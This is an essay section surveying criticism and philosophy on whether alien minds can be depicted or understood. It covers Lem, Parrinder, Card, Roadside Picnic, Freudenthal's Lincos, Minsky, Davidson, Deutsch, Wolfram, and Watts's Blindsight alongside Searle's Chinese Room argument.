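The evidence therefore supports modest, often temporary effects on speed, attention and estimates. Nobody has found a language that removes its speakers' sense of self or lets them remember the future. But all of these experiments compare only humans, so they cannot show how far another species' language might reflect a different kind of brain. Louise thinks the heptapods developed their writing because it suited the way they already thought. If she is right, a person could master an alien language and still think like a human.

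## Critics on whether an alien mind can be written, 1972 to 1993

Between 1972 and 1993, critics argued over whether a human author can write an alien mind at all. The simplest complaint, that fictional aliens are just humans in disguise, was older. In *The Immense Journey* (1957), the anthropologist Loren Eiseley wrote that he had read about cabbage men, bird men and the loves of lizard men, and that every one of them was *Homo sapiens* in "an ill-fitting coat of feathers." They gave themselves away by having an eye for the pretty girl who steps out of the spaceship. Fans call such a character a human in a funny suit. Aldiss was later disappointed in the same way by the film *Alien*, whose monster finally looked to him like "another man in a monkey suit."

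Eiseley had a biological reason for his complaint. His chapter *Little Men and Flying Saucers* quotes William Williams, who believed that God had planned man from the beginning. Williams reasoned that the plan must also hold for vertebrates on Jupiter and Neptune, so there should be men there too. Eiseley said he would sooner consider having lunch with a purple polyp. He argued that Darwin had replaced the plan with natural selection, which makes a second human species extremely unlikely anywhere because life on each planet has its own history.

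This argument is about what probably exists, and it mostly concerns bodies. A novelist could accept all of it, invent the polyp, and still give it a human attraction to the pretty girl.

Lem objected more to the plots. Malmgren (1993), in *Self and Other in SF*, reports Lem's charge that American writers in particular had reduced contact to a single choice, "Rule them or be ruled by them" (a phrase from *Solaris*). Lem thought these writers were projecting their own fears onto the universe. Malmgren's example is a character in Robert Silverberg's *The Man in the Maze* who considers himself the leading expert on alien psychology because he is the only person who has ever said hello to an alien race. The character believes one should kill the stranger or "at least screw him up a little."

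The magazines of the early 1930s largely support Lem's charge. SF Encyclopedia lists several stories that end in genocide without apology, including Campbell's own "Invaders from the Infinite" (1932), and others in which humans wipe out the natives for a new home or a mine. But Edmond Hamilton, who wrote many stories of this kind, also wrote "A Conquest of Two Worlds" (1932), in which a young man from Earth joins the last Martians resisting a human invasion and then leads a doomed revolt on Jupiter. In Weinbaum's fiction, neither Jarvis nor Tweel rules the other. A writer can avoid Lem's charge by changing the plot, without inventing a stranger mind.

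### Parrinder's paradox

Parrinder (1979), in *The Alien Encounter*, raises a problem that a different plot would not solve. Readers can understand a description of an alien only by comparing or contrasting it with things they already know. Giving the alien a meaning therefore brings it within a human view of the world. If an author avoided every such connection, readers would have nothing to understand, because "the utterly alien would also be the meaningless." Parrinder concludes that the silliest bug-eyed monster and the most thoughtful alien in literature differ only in degree.

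Parrinder also concludes that every alien is partly a metaphor for something human. The writer gives some human behavior to a creature put together from animals, plants, minerals, devils, robots or foreigners. In Asimov's "Victory Unintentional" (1942), the inhabitants of Jupiter are proud, warlike and unable to bear a loss of face. They try to frighten some visitors from Earth, not realizing that the visitors are robots, and surrender when poison gas has no effect on the robots. Parrinder reads the inhabitants of Jupiter as the wartime Japanese in disguise.

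Aldiss's novel *The Dark Light Years* (1964) has a more elaborate metaphor. Its utods are peaceful six-legged creatures who love their own dung. Humans shoot six of them on sight and put two more in a London zoo, where the director tries to show friendliness by defecating in front of them. One utod warns that any theory they form about humans is "bound to be utodomorphic." This supports Parrinder, because a creature that worries about reading itself into others thinks much as a literary critic does.

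However, Parrinder's argument proves less than it seems to. People can describe things only with human concepts, but that doesn't make the things human. A mathematician can work out that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners and 32 edges, even though nobody can picture one. Similarly, an author could set out what a creature notices, remembers and pursues without making it resemble a person.

Parrinder could reply that "corner" is a neutral word, whereas people learned "remember" and "pursue" by talking about themselves and each other. This makes it hard to describe an alien mind from the inside. Parrinder notes that Lem's novels never leave the human viewpoint, and calls them "eloquent statements of an impasse." He thinks a writer has to distort the language of the story itself to get past it. He admires William Golding's *The Inheritors* (1955), which conveys the consciousness of Neanderthals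 through sensations and images instead of our usual concepts. But Neanderthals were close relatives of ours, so Golding was describing minds less alien than an ocean's.

### Two kinds of alien

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, accepted Parrinder's main point. "One cannot depict the totally alien," he wrote in a 1980s essay that Malmgren quotes, and he considered even "friendly" a human category. But he thought critics should distinguish anthropocentric aliens from unknowable ones. Anthropocentric aliens exaggerate human traits to help us examine our own problems. Unknowable aliens are strange at the "most basic level," and no explanation fully removes that strangeness. He modeled meeting such an alien on the human encounter with God.

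In his story "In Alien Flesh," Benford tries to convey such an encounter by breaking his sentences into fragments at the moment of contact. In these fragments, light groans and sound forms a lattice. Malmgren believes this gives readers a chance to become the alien. But readers seem more likely to feel like a bewildered human, because the fragments don't show what the alien does with such sensations or what it wants.

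Malmgren traces Benford's two kinds of alien to two ways of inventing them. An author who extrapolates extends something that exists logically, so a reader can trace the alien back to us, while an author who speculates makes a leap of imagination. Readers can finish interpreting an extrapolated alien once they have seen what it says about people, but no reading fully explains a speculative one. He advises authors who want this effect to show what the alien does rather than what it is. The group mind in Clarke's *Childhood's End*, for example, transforms human children into something that makes rivers flow uphill.

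How an author arrived at an idea doesn't determine how strange it will seem, which is a problem for this scheme. Egan later reasoned carefully from a theorem about tiles to the squid in his carpets, and they are stranger than most of what other writers have reached by leaps. A leap can also produce something familiar. God, Benford's own model, gets angry and forgives people in much of what believers have written about him.

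### Card's scale

The American novelist Orson Scott Card drew a similar distinction in *Speaker for the Dead* (1986), one of his stories about Ender Wiggin. Ender's sister sorts strangers into four groups. The first two are humans, from another country or from another world. The third are ramen (singular "raman"), members of another species whom we can still recognize as human. They can talk with us and settle differences. The fourth are varelse, the truly alien, with whom no conversation is possible.

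Malmgren roughly equates Card's ramen with Benford's anthropocentric aliens, and Card's varelse with Benford's unknowable ones. The match is very rough because Card's varelse include all animals, and people can partly understand some animals, as a dog's owner usually can when it wants a walk.

The scale becomes dangerous when someone uses it to decide whom to fight. One passage in *Xenocide* (1991) reads, "With varelse, there can be no dialogue. Only war." Card had already shown this danger in *Ender's Game* (1985). Insect-like aliens destroy a human ship and its crew, and neither species can talk to the other. Earth trains gifted children to fight the aliens. At eleven, Ender passes what he thinks is a simulated final exam by attacking the aliens' home planet, then learns that the battle was real and that he has killed ten billion of them.

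Ender later shares the thoughts of the last surviving queen. In her species only queens matter as individuals, so killing a few workers is not murder, and she had seen killing a few humans the same way. When she understood what she had done, she was horrified, and her people never attacked again.

The officer in charge of Ender's training argued that if the other side can't tell you its story, you can never be sure it isn't trying to kill you. That is true, but not knowing what the aliens wanted was only a reason to be careful, and humans treated it as proof that they had to exterminate them. The scale encourages this mistake because "varelse" sounds like a permanent fact about a creature, when it may only mean that nobody has learned to talk to it yet. Card knew this, and had another character in *Xenocide* remark that "varelse" is just a name for an intelligence that humans have decided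 to kill.

Card's remedy is to assume that strangers are ramen and ask them questions. In *Speaker for the Dead*, small pig-like natives called pequeninos have cut open two of the scientists who were studying them. Ender asks them why and takes their answers at face value. They meant it as an honor, because a pequenino who dies this way grows into a tree and lives on, and they didn't know that humans can't do the same. The killings look senseless until someone supplies that fact. But Malmgren complains that the pequeninos turn out to have human curiosity, guilt and ambition, and that they "talk like hard-headed midwesterners."

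Card's humans bring the aliens into their own community by talking to them. Communication is less comfortable in Damon Knight's "Stranger Station", where a man named Wesson spends four months on a space station with a crab-like alien. When he finally thinks he understands its intentions, he tries to tell the station's computer and finds that he no longer understands English, which cuts him off from the human community.

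### Litter and a clear answer

In *Roadside Picnic* (1972), the Russian brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky never show their aliens. The visitors have come and gone before the novel begins, leaving six contaminated areas called Zones. EBSCO's *Roadside Picnic by Boris Strugatsky* describes a story set thirty years later in Harmont, Canada, where an international institute and scavengers known as stalkers compete for what the visitors left. A review on Jack Deighton's blog, *Roadside Picnic by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky* (2014), lists hell slime, death lamps, black sparks, lobster eyes and rattling napkins among the finds.

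These names describe what the things look like or do to people, because nobody knows what they are for. An "empty" is two copper discs with a gap between them. A hand can pass through the gap, but no force can push the discs together or pull them apart. People do find uses for some objects, such as batteries that never run down, but the physicist Valentine Pilman suspects that people are hammering nails with microscopes.

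The novel's title also comes from Pilman, who compares the visitors to people who stop their car by a wood, have a picnic and drive away. In the morning the animals creep out and find spark plugs, oil and apple cores. On this theory the visitors meant nothing by their litter and may not have noticed us. Pilman mentions other theories, including one that they left samples on purpose for humanity to study. In a 1983 analysis of the novel in *Science Fiction Studies*, Lem suggested that an unmanned ship might have broken up and fallen to Earth in six pieces.

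The same debris fits all three stories, and researchers in Harmont are worse off than Lem's solarists, who could at least do something to the ocean and wait for a response. The Strugatskys nearly get around Parrinder's difficulty, because they don't have to describe the visitors' thoughts in human words. Every motive attributed to the visitors is a character's guess, and the reader sees the character make it. But this means the novel contains only evidence that an alien mind was once there.

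Terry Carr's "The Dance of the Changer and the Three," a Nebula and Hugo finalist that Telltale Books dates to September 1968, does the opposite with the Loarra, energy beings who are quite willing to talk. The narrator, who works for a human mining expedition on their planet, retells one of their great myths in chatty English and warns that much of it is only an approximation. The Loarra have also killed most of the expedition. They don't seem hostile, and neither the myth nor anything they tell him makes their reason clear.

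Benford's favorite example of how the Loarra think, which Malmgren repeats, is their insistence that "two and two are orange." Such a line is harder to write well than it looks. If the Loarra always said "orange" where we say "four," then "orange" would simply be their word for four, and the sentence would be ordinary arithmetic. If their answers followed no pattern, readers couldn't distinguish them from noise, which anyone can write. Carr needs enough of a pattern to suggest that the Loarra have reasons, but not so much that a dictionary would explain everything. The myth provides that pattern because its events clearly matter to the Loarra and follow from one another in some way, so a reader can believe that the killing did too.

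### Strange or merely convenient

Readers of either story may suspect that the author knows no more than the characters do. A writer who leaves an alien unexplained may have worked out a consistent creature and hidden part of it, or may just be using the mystery to get from one scene to the next. One way to tell is whether the alien keeps its habits when breaking them would make the plot run more smoothly.

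Most of *Roadside Picnic* does well on this test. The Zone has patches of crushing gravity, which stalkers locate by throwing metal nuts ahead of them, and which kill major characters as readily as minor ones. The exception is a golden sphere that is said to grant wishes. It gives the hero something to look for in the last chapter, but a machine that grants human wishes fits badly with visitors who may never have noticed humans.

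A later alien, the giant spider called the Weaver in China Miéville's *Perdido Street Station* (2000), works less well. The Weaver perceives reality as a web and acts to make it more beautiful. Matthews (2023), in *The Alien, the Artificial, and the Extended*, praises how Miéville lets its speech drift in and out of intelligibility. The Weaver's goal is simple and unlike ours. But nobody else can judge the web, so anything the Weaver does might count as an improvement, including carrying the heroes off just as the militia is about to arrest them.

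Consistent aliens can be hard to build a story around. In Centauri Dreams' *Writing a Social Insect Civilization* (2025), a novelist describes designing intelligent hives that control mammals and use them as mobile hands. He worked out the creatures and their world before he thought about the story, then realized he could see no reason for the hives and humans to have anything to do with each other. War and trade seemed too stereotyped, so he was left without a plot.

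## The case that every intelligence can be understood, 1960 to 2011

While Lem was writing novels about failed contact, several mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers argued that contact ought to succeed. They thought humans could in principle understand any intelligent creature, even if they never had enough time, memory or tools to do it in practice.

Hans Freudenthal, a German-born mathematician at Utrecht University, designed a language for first contact with aliens by radio. He set it out in *Lincos: Design of a Language for Cosmic Intercourse* (1960), for recipients who know no human language and cannot be shown anything.

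### Lessons in dots

Freudenthal (1980), in *Towards a Cosmic Language*, begins with a lesson that doesn't work. The sender transmits four dots, an unknown signal POF, two dots, another unknown signal RIK, and six dots. This is supposed to mean "four plus two equals six," but it could also mean "four equals two subtracted from six," with POF as "equals" and RIK as "subtracted from." Freudenthal therefore teaches one word at a time, starting with RIK between equal numbers of dots. RIK could still mean "divides evenly into," since four divides evenly into four. But a listener who gets hundreds of examples, and never one with unequal numbers, will probably settle on "equals."

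The sender next teaches variables by transmitting 3+7=7+3, 3+11=11+3 and several similar equations, then 3+A=A+3. The listener can work out from these that A stands for any number. To teach the second as a unit of time, the sender gives the length of a dash in seconds, then does the same for longer and shorter dashes.

Freudenthal introduces people through a kind of radio play. The actors can only talk, at first only about mathematics, because the listener knows nothing else. One sets problems, another answers, and the first says "right" or "wrong." In an example Bassi gives in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, one actor asks what number multiplied by four makes ten. The answer 10/4 is true, but the questioner rejects it and accepts only 5/2. A careful listener can learn from this that an answer can be true without being approved. Later a new character appears who notices events and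 makes noises but cannot count or speak, and the actors call it an animal. The actors go on to promise, gamble and be polite. By the end of the chapter, one can ask another to forget something he has overheard, and the other can reply that he will try but may not succeed.

Freudenthal needed several hundred pages to teach about two hundred words, not counting mathematics and logic. He also assumed that his listeners' minds were like ours. Bassi adds that they would have to handle context and implication much as people do, and to hear a long pause as a stronger break than a short one. Lincos therefore shows how much a sender could teach from very little common ground if the listener already reasons and converses roughly as we do, but it cannot show that every intelligence is comprehensible.

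Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026) connects the project with intuitionism, the philosophy of Freudenthal's mentor L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that minds construct mathematics rather than discover it. If Brouwer was right, an alien who followed the first lesson would have revealed something about its mind as well as about numbers.

### Novels that take reason for granted

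Novelists mostly assumed the shared language that Freudenthal tried to build. Simons (2021), in *A Philosophy of First Contact*, describes a group of novels in which mathematics solves the problem of communication, including Carl Sagan's *Contact* (1985) and Jack McDevitt's *The Hercules Text* (1986). In *Contact*, astronomers recognize a series of prime numbers from space and find the plans for a machine in the same signal. Sagan, an astronomer, had written earlier that science is "the Greek of the interstellar Rosetta Stone." The assumption is much older than radio astronomy. In an 1894 novel by Flammarion, Martians warn humanity to leave Italy before a comet hits the Vatican, and people only argue about whether Martians could know the name "Italy."

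Isaac Asimov's *The Gods Themselves* (1972) is a harder case because its aliens live in another universe, where the force that holds atomic nuclei together is much stronger, but they still reason as humans do. Their young come in three sexes, one that reasons, one that feels and one that raises children, and have bodies so thin that they can melt into one another. The adults, called Hard Ones, exchange matter with Earth through the Electron Pump, which supplies both universes with energy. One of the young, Dua, realizes that the Pump will eventually make our sun explode. She sends warnings in clumsy English on strips of metal foil, and the humans who receive them understand her.

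Simons objects that a wide gap separates prime numbers from daily conversation. He borrows a phrase from Lem's *His Master's Voice*, whose narrator scoffs at "the myth of our cognitive universality." The objection is a fair criticism of *Contact*, whose aliens suddenly speak English, but Freudenthal had at least tried to cross the gap one word at a time.

### Minsky on things, causes and goals

The American AI researcher Marvin Minsky tried to explain why an alien should think as we do, which neither Freudenthal nor the novelists had done. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) calls his arguments "very weak" and promises success only with aliens who want to cooperate. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, and to solve new ones quickly. He writes that evolution took a trillion bird-years to produce flight, while people took only hundreds of person-years.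 He therefore sees no point in talking to coral animals, although they build on a larger scale than the pharaohs did. The metal swarm in Lem's *The Invincible* would presumably fail his test too.

His economics argument starts from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. Fifty features can be combined in about a quadrillion (2^50) ways, so a creature that remembered each scene as a whole would never see the same thing twice and could not learn from experience. A creature that divides the scene into objects can recognize today's river as yesterday's, even though the light has changed.

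Minsky builds the rest of a mind from there. The creature has to know which features it can change to get a result, so it needs the idea of a cause. It needs goals to tell whether it is making progress, and subgoals to break up problems too hard to solve in one piece. It must also be able to treat a finished thought as a single item inside another thought. Minsky thinks human grammar grew out of these needs, with nouns for objects, verbs for changes and clauses for thoughts within thoughts.

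In the essay, an imaginary critic asks why aliens couldn't see everything at once, as a flowing whole. Minsky replies that this would be very inefficient. A hologram makes it easy to check whether one picture contains a copy of another, but very hard to check whether two things in the picture stand in a certain relation. Chiang's heptapods fit Minsky's theory rather well, even though they write a sentence as a single design, because they build each design from separate signs and show how the signs are related.

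Minsky's list of what a problem-solver needs includes self-awareness, but he means only that it must look after its own welfare. A machine could monitor its battery without having any conscious experience. He also admits that he cannot prove that every intelligence uses subgoals. He expects them to because nobody has found another idea as powerful, which is some evidence, but it all comes from one species.

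### The machines that counted

The sparseness argument holds that, for certain ideas, anything similar is either the same idea or vastly more complicated, so minds that try simple ideas first will find the same ones. Minsky's main evidence is an experiment with Turing machines.

A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary computer. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a list of rules. At any moment it is in one of a few states. For each state and each symbol, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. With the right rules, such a machine can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Four rules are enough for one that counts:

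| State | Square contains | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | mark | mark | right | Out |
| Out | blank | mark | left | Back |
| Back | mark | mark | left | Back |
| Back | blank | blank | right | Out |

If this machine starts on a row of three marks, it runs to the right end and adds a fourth. Then it runs back to the left end, turns around and goes to add a fifth.

Minsky set out to list every possible set of rules for a machine and, with his student Daniel Bobrow, examined the first few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did something interesting all made a string of symbols longer by one, over and over. Minsky calls these A-machines and thinks they are the seeds of arithmetic. A growing mind would almost certainly come across one, and any different way of counting would be so much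 more complicated that the mind would find it much later, if ever.

Minsky adds that changing one fact of arithmetic forces changes to others. If someone declares 139 and 145 to be the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 plus 5 makes 3. He considers such systems useless for keeping track of real things. That is slightly unfair, since clocks treat 12 as 0, but a shepherd who counted 6 as 0 could lose six sheep without noticing.

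The experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. With two symbols, and counting "stop" as a possible next state, there are 64 machines with one state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three, so a few thousand machines are a tiny sample of the very smallest. A Turing machine also works by putting separate marks in separate squares, so it is unsurprising that the first useful thing it does is add one more mark. A mind that did not work with separate marks might search through other kinds of processes.

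Minsky has a partial answer to this. Powerful enough computers of different kinds can imitate one another, so an idea that is simple for one needs at most the extra rules for the imitation to work on another. But for an idea as small as counting, those rules could easily be longer than the idea itself.

He acknowledges where sparseness stops working. Complicated ideas can vary in many ways, and people are bad at judging which of their ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy to us, but an alien might find it astonishing. If the aliens have evolved far beyond worrying about survival and control of their surroundings, we may be unable to sympathize with their concerns. He hopes we could still discuss how they keep account of space and time, which might serve as "universal currency." That would help with trade and engineering, but it probably wouldn't help us understand each other's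 grief or humor.

A later version of this case covers fewer aliens and is easier to defend. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) argues that we need to understand only the aliens who build radio or laser transmitters, since we have no way to find the others. Anyone who builds a transmitter must understand some physics and be able to plan. Stapledon's bird flocks would be an exception, because they transmit without any engineering.

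### Davidson's untranslatable Plutonians

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether the idea of a wholly incomprehensible way of thinking makes sense. He observed that people who believe in such ways of thinking always explain them in ordinary words. Whorf, for example, claimed that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated," yet he used English to tell his readers what Hopi sentences meant.

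Davidson ties having concepts to having a language, so he holds that two groups think in truly different schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages. If some creatures made noises that no one could translate at all, we could treat the noises as speech only by assuming that the creatures meant to assert things they believed. But we can hardly attribute detailed beliefs to them without translating some of what they say, so we would have no evidence that the noises were a language.

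Davidson considers the objection that small differences between languages might add up. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian.

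Davidson also describes how successful interpretation works. Suppose a ketch, a type of boat, sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently and has made no mistake about the boat. To interpret him, we assume that most of what he believes is true. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and Davidson argues that it is unavoidable because we could not begin to interpret anyone without it. It follows that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. But he doesn't conclude that all speakers share a single scheme, because he thinks that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same.

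McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He says that thinking about an alien's concepts requires using them, whereas he can think about its anatomy without having it. Both philosophers draw conclusions about what makes sense from what we could recognize, a step Thomas Nagel rejected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Nagel imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could talk to each other but could never understand some truths that other adults know. Likewise, there might be beings who understand truths that we never could.

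Davidson's argument is strongest against the idea of a creature whose thinking we cannot translate at all. He allows for partial failures, and says they make sense against a background of successful translation. Listeners to Lem's Golem XIV have that background because they understand much of what it tells them, so they have good reason to believe it when it says there is more they cannot understand.

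### A threshold that people have crossed

Greg Egan thinks humans could eventually follow anything an alien thinks. In a 2009 interview with the Australian magazine *Aurealis*, he compared minds to computers. An old home computer can do any calculation a new one can, if its owner is patient enough to keep swapping disks. Egan suspects that general intelligence has a similar threshold, and that humans crossed it when they mastered abstract reasoning. Other beings might think faster or know more, but with enough patience and a very large notebook, we could understand whatever they had to tell us. In his novel *Incandescence* (2008), creatures living inside a rock, with no view of the stars, work out Einstein's theory of gravity from how things move around them.

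The physicist David Deutsch went further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), calling people universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. If humans lacked only the speed or memory to grasp an alien's explanation, they could build machines to help. If no machine could help, part of the world would be inexplicable to humans in principle, and Deutsch regards belief in such a limit as an appeal to the supernatural.

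Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2012) describes the writer Michael Chorost's hope, drawn from Deutsch, that people meeting an advanced civilization would do better than a preliterate tribe puzzling over Wikipedia on an iPad, because we know how to study what we don't understand. However, *SETI* predicts that even good methods will have trouble with the motives of a much older civilization.

The comparison with computers has a weakness. A universal computer can carry out any other computer's calculation, but that is different from understanding it. Newton, the animal in Saberhagen's first Berserker story, plays respectable checkers without learning that it is playing a game. A person who worked through an alien's thoughts with pencil and paper might not understand them either.

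Deutsch could answer that people invent explanations and Newton cannot. That is true, but the case then no longer rests on what computers can do. It needs a separate reason to believe that the human ability to explain things has no limit. The success of science is encouraging, but people would have trouble identifying any ideas they were unable to think of.

### Different questions

Even a universal explainer has to ask about something before it can explain it. Rescher argues in *Extraterrestrial Science* that science comes from an interaction between nature and inquirers, whose bodies, senses and societies shape the result. An intelligent species at the bottom of a dark ocean might have an excellent theory of currents and no astronomy. Its science and ours could both be true without sharing any questions. Sagan and others thought that everyone in the same universe must arrive at the same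 science, but IAI's *Aliens might not have the same physics as us* argues that this doesn't follow, because laws can hold everywhere without everyone discovering them.

*Xenology*, a study of extraterrestrial life, gives the example of astronomers at two longitudes on Mercury. One group would see the sun rise, stop, set and then rise again. The other would see something quite different and build a different cosmology. But if the two groups compared notes, they could work out a single orbit that explained both views.

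Rescher compares alien science to the human science of the distant future, which he thinks is also beyond us now. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes his remark that our questions "cannot outreach the limited horizons of our concepts." The ancient Romans had never thought of electronic computers, so they could not have predicted how computers would affect society. But a Roman baby brought up today could learn to program one. Rescher's comparison therefore suggests that humans could not understand alien science at first, and perhaps not for centuries, but it doesn't show that they could never learn it.

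Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, thinks alien intelligence is all around us. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he bases this view on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any process whose behavior is not obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as any other. By this standard, the weather's computations are as sophisticated as a brain's. A spacecraft could send probes into a swirling storm, record how the storm changed, and send more. In the abstract, this exchange would be hard to distinguish from a conversation with Earth.

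Wolfram's favorite evidence comes from tiny programs that start with a row of black and white cells and use a rule to produce the next row. In the program called Rule 30, a new cell is black if exactly one of these conditions is true: the old cell to its left was black, or at least one of the old cells directly above it and to its right was black. From a single black cell, this produces a pattern so irregular that people use it to generate random numbers. He wrote in 2022 that even fairly basic things about it were still not understood.

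Minsky also searched through small programs, and found counting. Wolfram found patterns that resemble neither counting nor failure, which suggests that the first results depend on the kind of program searched. Minsky could reply that an unreadable pattern isn't an idea, and he does reject the wider claim that a storm is intelligent. He sees no sense in using the same word if nobody can say how a storm's intelligence resembles ours. Minsky is right for the purposes of this report, because Wolfram himself finds no obvious way to attribute goals to the weather, and nothing suggests that a storm uses its computations to solve a problem.

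Wolfram's better point is about translation between these computations, which he thinks must be possible in principle because they are equivalent. But he doubts that an observer like us could always translate in practice and remain the same observer. He thinks the human idea of excitement might carry over to dogs, but can't say what it would mean for the weather.

### In principle, in time, and in agreement

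People in this debate often treat three claims as one: that humans could understand an alien, that they could do so in time for it to matter, and that the alien would share human values.

Most of the arguments from Minsky to Deutsch concern whether people could understand an alien at all, not how long it would take. Suppose an alien brain performs a quadrillion simple operations a second, a rough figure often given for the human brain. Someone working through them by hand at one a second would need about 32 million years to follow a single second of its thought. Computers would shorten this enormously, but somebody would still have to make sense of the results. Lem's solarists fail for a century, but this is no evidence against Deutsch, since understanding could be possible and still take longer than that.

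People can also understand an intelligence without agreeing with it. Minsky argues that every intelligence needs the idea of a goal, but not any particular goal. A paperclip maximizer would need everything on his list, including objects, causes, memory, planning and a concern for its own survival. His arguments are therefore compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Egan's notebook would help people follow the maximizer's reasoning, but would not give them a reason to share its goal.

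Two of these thinkers did add assumptions about values. In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson wrote that an interpreter tries to see the other person as "a lover of the good" as well as a believer of truths. But an interpreter can make sense of Bostrom's sand-counting machine by attributing to it true beliefs about sand and one very odd desire. Deutsch believes there are moral truths, which people can discover much as they discover physical ones. If he is right, old civilizations might come to agree about right and wrong, but that depends on his view of morality and does not follow from their ability to explain things.

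Asimov's Hard Ones understand physics at least as well as humans do, and they know the Electron Pump will destroy our sun. They keep it running because their own universe is short of energy.

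## Blindsight and intelligence without consciousness, 2006

Minsky's list of what a problem-solver needs allows for a mind that feels nothing. The Canadian writer Peter Watts, who trained as a marine biologist, based his first-contact novel *Blindsight* (2006) on this possibility. Its aliens solve problems far better than people do but have no phenomenal consciousness.

In *Peter Watts*, an interview with the author, Knych traces the idea to an afterword by the biologist Richard Dawkins, which Watts read about fifteen years before he wrote the novel. Dawkins pointed out that one can imagine a robot made of meat that does everything people do without being aware of any of it. Philosophers call such a being a zombie. *Anthropocentrism and Consciousness in Science Fiction* (Mirina, 2024) reports that Watts said in a 2018 talk that he had meant the novel to explain what consciousness is for.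 But unconscious systems seemed able to perform every function he considered, and as his deadline approached, he wondered whether consciousness might have no function at all.

### Talking to Rorschach

In 2082, after alien probes have scanned the Earth, the spaceship *Theseus* travels half a light-year to look for whoever sent them. It finds a city-sized object orbiting a dark body ten times as massive as Jupiter. The object calls itself Rorschach and speaks fluent English, apparently learned by listening to human conversations.

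The ship's linguist, Susan James, shares her brain with three other personalities, who take turns with her talking to Rorschach. Its answers sound right but contain almost no information. When one of the personalities, Sascha, asks whether it sent the probes, it replies, "We send many things many places." Sascha then says two ambiguous sentences, "Our cousins lie about the family tree" and "We do not like annoying cousins." "Lie" can mean to deceive or to be somewhere, and "annoying cousins" can mean cousins who annoy people or the act of annoying cousins. Rorschach says only that it would like to know about this tree. A crewmate takes this as a request for clarification, but Sascha replies that it is just a follow-up question, which a speaker can produce by picking out a noun. Later she tries a made-up word and then an obscene insult. The next time Rorschach calls, it says hello as if nothing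 had happened. James concludes that "pattern-matching doesn't equal comprehension."

This evidence is weaker than the crew thinks, because people often let ambiguities pass and an alien might not care about insults. Rorschach also becomes much harder to dismiss as the ship approaches. It swears when a probe gets too close, sneers that the crew takes it for "nothing but a Chinese Room," and threatens James by name. She decides that it must be following rules that produce threats. She may be right, but if she can explain any reply this way, no conversation could prove her wrong.

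### The man in the room

The American philosopher John Searle described the Chinese Room in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which are excellent answers. Searle argued that the man understands none of the exchange and that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program cannot be enough to produce understanding.

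A common reply to Searle is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle's critics say that the man's head would then hold two systems, and that the one he knows nothing about would understand Chinese.

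The rule book also has to be much more sophisticated than Searle's picture suggests. It cannot list an answer for every possible conversation, because a vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10^120 strings of forty words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the sensible ones would still outnumber the atoms in the Earth. The rules must therefore work the answers out, keeping track of who said what and how things in the world are related, and it is much less obvious that such a system understands nothing.

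Watts's narrator, Siri Keeton, calls Searle's argument a fallacy because the understanding belongs to the whole room, and remarks that nobody expects a single neuron to understand English. Yet the crew uses "Chinese Room" to mean something that does not understand. Both uses make sense if there are two kinds of understanding. Rorschach can use words to stall, frighten and mislead people, which is a kind of understanding, but it may have no experience of meaning anything by them.

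Searle wanted to show that the Chinese Room lacks understanding. Watts is more interested in whether that lack would put it at a disadvantage, so he gives his version, Rorschach, a warship's firepower and a reason to fight. He told Knych that he had the Chinese Room in mind when he wrote Rorschach, though many readers now compare it to a chatbot. He also said that pattern matching might amount to comprehension, since nobody knows what comprehension is.

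### The scramblers

The crew calls the creatures inside Rorschach scramblers. They look like brittle stars, with long, many-jointed arms around a central body, but they have no genes, and Rorschach seems to build them. The crew captures two and names them Stretch and Clench. Researchers heat them painfully with microwaves until they answer questions, and the scramblers earn short breaks by working through proofs and theorems. They get faster with practice. They also tap messages to each other between their cells, and when Rorschach breaks the cells open, they try to carry home what they have learned. Unlike the metal swarm in Lem's *The Invincible*, scramblers can solve problems their ancestors never met.

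Their motives are much less strange. They act to survive, defend their relatives and remove threats. The ship's first biologist, Isaac Szpindel, warns the others not to think of Rorschach as a mammal that looks after its young, and compares it to a dandelion seed, which cannot know what it will find where it lands. But he predicts its behavior with game theory, which works for any player that wants to win. In his notes to the novel, Watts writes that natural selection must shape life wherever it evolves. His scramblers are therefore almost the reverse of Bostrom's sand counter, which has a bizarre goal but might be conscious.

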